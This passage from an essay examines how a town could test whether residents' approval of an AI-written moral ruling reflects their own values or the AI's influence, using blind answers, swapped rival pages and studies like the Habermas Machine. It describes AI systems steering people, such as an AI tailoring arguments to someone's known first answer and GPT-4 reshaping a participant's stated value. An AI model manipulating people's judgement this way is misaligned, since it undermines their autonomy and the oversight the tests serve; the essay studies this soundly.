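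Having an independent opinion doesn't always stop people from being swayed by an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates were on average about halfway between their independent assessments and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made them more accurate or less.

Confidence may partly explain who keeps their first answer when the AI disagrees. In a study of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This fits Tamura and colleagues' finding about less confident people in the switch dilemma. It also suggests that answering first would protect residents least on new questions, where they are probably less confident.

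### When resistance improves the vote

Resistance to good advice is a drawback in radiology, but it can improve a vote on fidelity. In the suggestible town, seeing the AI's page raises residents' acceptance of faithful answers from 80% to 95% and of unfaithful ones from 20% to 80%. If answering before they see the page halves both increases, they will accept 87.5% of faithful answers and 50% of unfaithful ones. Their approval is then better evidence that an answer is faithful, even though they are no better at telling good reasons from bad.

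The opposite happens if people judge poorly on their own but weigh the page's reasons well. In the earlier example of such a town, the page raised acceptance of faithful answers from 60% to 90% and lowered acceptance of unfaithful ones from 40% to 30%. Halving the page's influence would change the final figures to 75% and 35%. The table shows how likely an approved answer is to be faithful if the probability was 50% before the vote.

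| | Page shown immediately | Page's influence halved |
|---|---|---|
| People accept what they read | 54% | 64% |
| People weigh the reasons | 75% | 68% |

A drop in the AI's influence isn't necessarily an improvement, because pride in their first answers may stop residents from responding to a good argument. If the town only wants a measurement, it should keep the blind answers anonymous and tell residents they are free to change their minds. For the same reason, asking the same people twice may underestimate how far the page would move residents who hadn't answered first. Comparing two separate groups avoids this problem.

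The town should also keep the blind answers from the AI until it has finished writing. If the AI knew Ruth's answer, it could choose arguments to shift her view. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used people's first ratings in this way.

### Hiding the source instead

The town could show everybody the page without saying that an AI wrote it. This would take less work than blind elicitation, and it might stop Karl from voting yes simply because he trusts the AI. But residents would still see the answer, so Ruth could anchor on it and the comparison with a forged signature could still persuade Tomas.

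Hiding that advice came from an AI would probably remove little of its influence. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice moved people about as far when it was attributed to a moral adviser as when it was attributed to ChatGPT. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between naming an AI and naming a philosopher as the source. In Wolff's fourth study, participants followed opposing advice in 13.1% of cases when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 16.7% when it was attributed to an earlier participant, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sources also had similar influence in his other three studies, which covered sacrificial and everyday dilemmas.

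These experiments compared one named source with another and didn't test unattributed advice. An earlier participant has no special authority, so the human label is less likely to have matched the AI's prestige. But Wolff didn't check whether people had noticed who was supposed to be advising them. Karl also has a reason to trust the AI that the participants lacked, because he knows it has studied his town's judgements. Removing that information could matter more than removing the name ChatGPT from advice about a trolley problem.

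Another problem with concealment is that residents have a reasonable interest in knowing where a proposed rule came from. The town could hide the source during a trial vote and reveal it afterward, but keeping it secret when residents adopt the rule would be hard to defend.

### Whether a blind answer is worth having

Residents asked about the software before they see the AI's answer may answer more or less at random. People will give opinions even on laws that don't exist, so 58% support for answer A doesn't show that the town has a view. If 60% of this group had no view and chose by coin toss, they would contribute 30 of the 58 percentage points, and the other residents would have to favour answer A by 70% to 30%. In practice, people without a view often react to a word in the question, so their answers wouldn't split so evenly.

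To check for this, the town should let people answer "I don't know" before they have access to the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. Just being able to ask an AI for advice made people much less likely to decline. The questions had right answers, so the effect on moral questions could differ. But a vote held after everyone has read the page might also hide how many residents started with no view.

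The town could also ask some of the blind group again a week later. If a third of them switched sides without seeing anything new, their answers would be a poor guide to what the town's values imply. The exposure effect would still show how much the vote's result depended on the page. Someone who thinks there was no earlier answer to be faithful to can accept this measurement without treating the 58% as the town's true view.

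Blind answers can also be consistent but uninformed. Residents may not know that the software makes up new sentences, and may change their minds when they find out. This is the main reason to let a group discuss background material. If 73% of that group chose answer A, readers of the page would seem to have reached roughly the view they would have reached through their own reflection. If only 45% did, the town should suspect that the page had steered readers, but it should also check whether the discussion had gone wrong.

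The background material influences people's answers, and so does the wording of the question. "May software speak for a dead man without his consent?" draws attention to consent, while "May a family decide how to use a dead man's messages?" draws attention to the family. The town can measure the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of the blind group. If 66% chose answer A under the first wording and 50% under the second, the average would still be 58%, but the wording would matter about as much as the AI's page.

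If both groups in the main comparison receive the same wording and background material, any effect these have equally on both groups cancels out of the 17-point difference but still shifts the 58%. The town should therefore have supporters of both answers check the materials, and the AI shouldn't write them. If it did, it could describe the software in terms that favour answer A and influence the supposedly blind group before anyone had seen the AI's page.

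The problem is harder in a town whose residents already consult AI systems about everyday matters, because they may have absorbed the systems' way of thinking before the town asks them anything. The Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation* summarises six studies in which people used AI to estimate companies' credit ratings. Over three sessions, the estimates people made before seeing the AI's suggestions became more similar to those suggestions. These initial estimates also became more accurate, so people may have been learning something useful. But a researcher who used the initial estimates from later sessions to measure unaided judgement would have missed the AI's earlier influence.

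Some residents might also consult a chatbot during the blind survey. The town could reduce this by asking people in person, with their phones put away, before it announces the AI's answer. But this can't remove habits of thought that residents have picked up from using AI over several years. Comparing regular users with residents who rarely use AI would give only a rough idea of this influence, because the two groups will differ in other ways, such as age.

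Earlier exposure can make the page look less influential than it is. Suppose one in five people in the blind group had already asked a chatbot about the software, and its answer had affected them as much as the page affected its readers. About 61% of the blind group would then choose answer A, instead of 58%, and the measured exposure effect would fall from 17 points to about 14. If everyone had received the same answer from a chatbot before the survey, the measured effect could be close to zero, however much AI had shaped the town's view.

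## Showing people rival answers

Even if a blind survey missed the exposure effect because residents had already used chatbots, giving some of them the case for answer B would show how easily the town's view could change.

For this, the town needs rival answers: two or more different extrapolations from the same values, each presented with the argument for it. It can run a swapped-answer test, giving opposite answers to random groups to measure how far a vote depends on what people happened to read. Or it can let everyone see all the answers and choose between them, which may improve the vote itself.

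### Working out who follows the answer

Suppose 400 randomly chosen residents read the AI's page for answer A, and 75% of them then choose A. Another 400 read an equally long page for answer B, and 45% of them choose A. Assume for now that nobody reacts against what they read, so nobody picks an answer only because they saw the case for its rival. The residents then divide as follows:

- 45% choose A whatever they read, since that many chose it after seeing only the case for B.
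- 25% choose B whatever they read, since that many chose it after seeing only the case for A.
- The other 30% choose the answer they are shown.

The town approves answer A by 75 to 25 if the AI presents A, and answer B by 55 to 45 if the AI presents B instead. The majority for A is therefore poor evidence that A is faithful, because the same residents would have given B a majority too.

An ordinary vote on answer A can't reveal this. The table adds two other invented towns where A also gets 75%.

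| | Chose A after reading A's page | Chose A after reading B's page | Always A | Always B | Follow the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer town | 75% | 68% | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| The example | 75% | 45% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Looser town | 75% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 55% |

Answer A keeps its majority in the firmer town whichever page people read, but in the looser town B would win by 80 to 20 if the AI had presented it.

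Some people do react against what they read, which would make 30% an underestimate of the share who follow the page. If 10% of residents pick the opposite of whatever it recommends, 40% must be following it to produce the same results. From the two percentages alone, the share of followers could be anywhere from 30% to 55%. With 400 people in each group, the 30-point gap also has a sampling margin of error of about 6 points. The margin on B's 55% is about 5 points, so its majority is only just outside the margin of error.

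Adding a blind group would let the town measure each page's effect separately. If 58% of that group chose answer A, then A's page raised support for A by 17 points, and B's page lowered it by 13.

The most informative votes are those that went against the page the resident had read. Forty-five percent of residents chose A after reading only the case for B, compared with 25% who chose B after reading only the case for A. This suggests that the town leans towards A. But B's page may just have been badly written, so the town would want to try more than one page for each answer.

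Even in the firmer town, the stable majority might come from anger at the clerk who forged signatures rather than from fidelity, because a swapped-answer test misses influences that work for only one answer.

### Planting an answer that must be wrong

Answers A and B are both at least defensible, so the town can't learn by comparing them how often its residents would approve something their values forbid. It could find out by showing them a rival answer it already knows is unfaithful to those values, such as the broader version of answer B, which lets a family override a will.

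Suppose a random group reads a polished page arguing for the planted answer and 65% accept it. If other unfaithful answers fare about as well, a resident's yes can only be weak evidence that an answer is faithful. Even if every resident accepted every faithful answer, a yes would be only 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as likely for a faithful answer as for an unfaithful one. If 20% accepted the planted answer, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 5. The actual ratio would depend on how often residents accept faithful answers, which the town could estimate by running the same test with the faithful answer to a question that its record clearly settles.

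A test like this requires the town to mislead some of its residents. The town could limit the harm by using a few hundred volunteers who know that some pages may be wrong, and by showing them the other pages before they go home. But volunteers who expect a trick will probably read more carefully than voters do, which would make residents seem more attentive than they are.

The ordinary swapped-answer test needs less deception because the AI can honestly describe each page as the best case it could make from the town's values. But this wording gives Karl less reason to defer than "this is what your values imply" would. If the town plans to use the more confident wording in the vote, a test with the cautious wording will underestimate the number of followers.

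### When everyone reads both cases

Showing everybody both pages makes it harder to follow a recommendation. Karl can't just vote for what the AI says when it has argued for both answers. Irene may find nothing silly on either page, so she needs another way to choose. Tomas sees the comparison with a bundle of letters next to the one with a forged signature, and can ask which fits better. Ruth might still stay close to whichever page she saw first. The town can measure that effect by showing half its residents A first and the other half B first, then comparing the two groups' votes.

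Political scientists have studied similar contests, because voters usually hear from more than one side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing framings of two issues, limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it. If this holds for moral questions, adding a page for answer B won't cancel the effect of a better-argued page for answer A.

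Wolff tested competing moral advice in the third study of his dissertation. His 361 participants considered two dilemmas about sacrificing people and two everyday conflicts, one about a hamster and one about a neighbour. For each, they read two short pieces of advice with reasons, one attributed to an AI and the other to a person shown in a photograph. ChatGPT had written both. The two advisers sometimes agreed and sometimes recommended opposite options. Participants then marked their decision on a 100-point slider.

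When the advisers agreed, their recommendation made a difference of about 24 points in the sacrificial dilemmas and 26 in the everyday ones. When they disagreed, participants followed the AI 46% to 52% of the time and the human adviser 44% to 52%, depending on the dilemma. The order of the advisers made no statistically significant difference, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

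Opposing advice seems to have roughly cancelled out. In three of the four dilemmas, the split between the options when the advisers disagreed was within about a percentage point of the split when they agreed, counting together people advised toward either option. In the hamster dilemma, though, 25% chose the altruistic option when the advisers disagreed, compared with 37% when they agreed. Since no group decided without advice, the study can't show whether conflicting advice returned people to the views they would have held on their own. Conflicting advice left few people undecided, with at most about one in ten giving no preference in each dilemma.

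Wolff concludes that people were guided by the content of the advice and by how helpful they found it. His evidence about content comes from cases where the advisers agreed. When they disagreed, each extra point on the AI's helpfulness rating roughly doubled the odds that a participant had followed the AI, and each extra point for the human adviser roughly halved them. But participants rated the advisers after deciding, and Wolff acknowledges that they may have called an adviser helpful because it supported what they already wanted. The ratings therefore can't show that people compared the advisers' arguments on their merits.

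In Wolff's sacrificial dilemmas, people had about half the odds of following the AI when the person in the photograph was of their own sex. He assigned the photographs at random, so this result is harder to explain as an after-the-fact justification. But it may be due to chance, because he examined many factors and found no clear effect of this one in the everyday dilemmas. Leaving names and faces off the town's pages would avoid the risk of such an effect, with little downside.

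### Choosing among an AI's drafts

The Habermas Machine, the best-known system for putting several AI-written texts to a group, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

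In a typical session, about five people discuss three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other directly. For each question:

1. Everyone spends five minutes privately writing an opinion and usually some reasons for it.
2. The system drafts several group statements from these opinions, and participants rate and rank them.
3. Participants write criticisms of the winning statement.
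4. The system drafts revised statements, and participants rank those too.
5. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This method combines blind elicitation with a choice of answers. People write down their opinions before seeing anything from the AI, so researchers can compare those opinions with the AI's statements. Tessler and colleagues did this by converting the texts into numbers that placed them on a scale from agreement to disagreement. When a group was divided on a question, the minority made up 29% of it on average. The minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements written after the criticisms.

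A check like this is useful to the town because it doesn't rely on anyone's approval. Residents could write blind answers with reasons, and researchers could see whether the AI's page reflects them. But the method detects only which side a text leans towards. A page could lean towards answer A exactly as much as the residents do and still defend it with a value they don't hold.

Approval of the statements is harder to interpret. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time to one written by a human mediator, who was a fellow participant with some training and the promise of a bonus for winning. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases. They might have done so only because they had worked on it, so another 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked statements, some of which used their criticisms and some of which ignored them.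 These people still ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher. This controls for the appeal of one's own effort, but it shows that people liked being heard, not that a statement follows from their values.

The system also chose the drafts for their predicted approval, so they weren't the kind of rival extrapolations the town needs. One part of the system wrote many candidates, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then used those predictions to hold a simulated election and showed people the winners. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, this selection contributed more than anything else to how strongly people endorsed the statements. Choosing drafts this way can ruin a vote as a test of fidelity. The damage may be smaller here, because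 the system based its predictions on opinions people had written unaided. But it had learned to make those predictions from rankings people gave after reading statements, so it could have learned what wording people like as well as what they believe.

The statements, or the process around them, also changed people's minds. Groups moved towards a common view over a session, and the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a position grew by about eight points. The gap didn't grow among 372 people who rated each other's opinions instead of AI statements. Human mediators produced a similar shift in the rounds where people preferred the mediators' statements, so a good synthesis may change minds whether a person or an AI writes it.

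In an online citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions in separate groups, and on some questions the groups' views moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. A defender of ratification could take this as a sign that reflection leads different groups to the same conclusions, while a sceptic would suspect that the AI all the groups used was biased.

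Tessler and colleagues looked for such a slant and found no significant tendency for people to move towards the side their group's statements favoured. But the estimate pointed in that direction, and the test relied on differences that happened to arise between groups. Randomly assigning groups to statements that lean one way or the other would be a stronger test.

Critics have objected to the system's aim as well as its evidence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation because participants can't interact directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two further objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation doesn't have to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions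 builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

The town could quickly run into the first problem. A system that seeks agreement might propose that "consent should normally be required, with due regard for the family's wishes". Supporters of both answers could endorse this, but the widow's son still wouldn't know whether his father's software may take part in the discussion about the house.

### Judging which value is wiser

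In Moral Graph Elicitation, people compare values instead of policies. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult requests. One of the requests came from a Christian girl who was thinking about having an abortion.

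GPT-4 interviewed each person about what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own, then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the person could correct. Under a card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT would look for signs of genuine interest and chances to guide someone towards their passions. Participants then read stories written by GPT-4 about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, such as from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

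The researchers picked the winning values using PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores higher when the values it beats have themselves beaten others. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score.

The interviews guard against part of what worries the sceptic. People start from their own experience, they need more than a borrowed slogan to produce a card, and the AI has no finished answer to promote at this stage. But the AI does choose the questions and write the card, and a transcript in the paper shows how much this can matter. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder. GPT-4 wrote a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would include false religions. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't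 guide conversations with all users, although the study aimed to build a shared target for training AI. She objected again, then accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians", though it left out her belief that abortion is wrong.

The comparisons have less protection against influence. Participants see both values, but GPT-4 writes the story to make moving from one to the other look like a gain in wisdom. The graph contained only one small loop of circular judgements. This could mean that people share a sense of which values are wiser, or that GPT-4 told consistent stories and people went along with them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that nobody yet knows by how much. A swapped-answer test would help here too. Half the participants would read about a parent who gives up discipline for curiosity, and the other half about one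 who learns that curiosity needs discipline. If most people in each group thought the parent had become wiser, the graph's arrow between those values would reflect the story.

In the study, participants chose cards written for their own request 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different request 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, which extrapolation requires. But people would also choose both kinds equally often if the cards were vague and pleasant enough to suit any request.

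At the end, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Eighty-nine percent said their value had ended up in a fair position. The paper's appendix describes this as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim. Someone can think their value was placed fairly without coming to prefer the one judged wiser. Participants had also just learned how other people voted, and the experiment with Reddit dilemmas found that learning this can change moral judgements.

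### Who writes the menu

In both procedures, an AI wrote the options that people compared. The 2026 follow-up on the Habermas Machine acknowledges that this can leave people poorly represented even if the system counts their votes fairly. The original machine prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its drafts diverse.

Leaving out an option can change the result. Suppose residents would choose answer A over answer B by 56 to 44. Nobody has mentioned answer C, under which the software may repeat messages the dead man actually wrote but may not make up new ones. If the town adds C and a "none of these" option, the vote might look like this:

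| Option | Two answers offered | Longer menu |
|---|---|---|
| A: only with his consent | 56% | 30% |
| B: the family decides | 44% | 27% |
| C: only his own words | not offered | 34% |
| None of these | not offered | 9% |

The 56% for A was a real preference over B, but it included many residents who liked something else better.

A blind survey is a good way to find missing options, because people can describe the rule they want before the AI suggests any. The town could then choose a short list that covers the main answers. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Fish and colleagues have worked out guarantees for selecting a set of statements that represents free-form opinions proportionally. Such a method could stop the AI from filling the list with versions of its own answer, although the AI might still misread people's opinions.

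Similar options can also split the vote. If 60% of residents want a consent rule and the AI offers two nearly identical versions, they might split 31 to 29, and a rival answer would win with 40%. Asking residents to rank the options avoids this if the town uses a counting rule that prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, as the Habermas Machine does.

### Making the contest fairer

One answer may win because somebody argued for it better. The town can reduce this risk by having different people write the two cases, preferably people who believe them. A supporter of answer B is more likely to think of the bundle of letters than an AI that has already settled on A. A second AI would help less if both systems learned from similar data and overlook the same things.

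Independent authors may still differ in talent. To find out how much this matters, the town could get two pages for each answer and pair them at random. The invented figures below show the share of residents who choose A after reading each pair.

| | Livelier page for B | Duller page for B |
|---|---|---|
| Livelier page for A | 57% | 74% |
| Duller page for A | 40% | 58% |

Here the choice of pages changes the result by up to 34 points, and A loses its majority in one of the four pairings. The town shouldn't conclude much from a narrow win. If all four figures were between 55% and 60%, the town would have good reason to think the writing hardly mattered.

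Matching the pages for length is easy and probably worthwhile. In the Habermas Machine study, the AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and length affected how people rated and ranked them. The AI's statements still won more endorsement after the researchers accounted for length. But equal length doesn't make two cases equally good. If answer A needs one paragraph and answer B needs four, a two-paragraph limit means padding A and leaving out part of the case for B.

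A weak rival can make the favourite look better than it is. If the AI presents answer A beside the rule that families may override a will, A might win 85% of the vote, but that would show only that residents take wills seriously. To prevent this, the town could include a rival only if a reasonable number of people in the blind group proposed something like it, and let those people approve the page.

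Showing a rival answer can also give it more standing than it deserves. Two pages of equal length, side by side, make it look as if the town's values support both answers about equally. If 90 in 100 residents would have chosen A unaided, this could make them doubt a view they had good reason to hold, and supporters of B could exploit it by demanding equal space. It would be better to publish the blind results after the vote, because residents who saw them beside the pages could follow the majority instead of the arguments. Rival pages would be best kept mainly for questions where the blind group was divided.

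Finally, a "none of these" option lets people reject all the answers. It matters most to residents who think the AI has misunderstood the question, since a forced choice between A and B would count them as supporting one of its answers. The option should come with space to say what is missing. Participants wrote criticisms of this kind for the Habermas Machine, and people generally preferred the statements that took those criticisms into account.

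The town also has to say what happens if "none of these" wins. If the status quo stays in place, which is close to answer B, supporters of B could vote for "none of these" and lose very little. But someone who rejected both answers because she wanted a total ban would then be voting for an arrangement she likes even less. A separate "I don't know" option would keep people with no view from being counted with either group.
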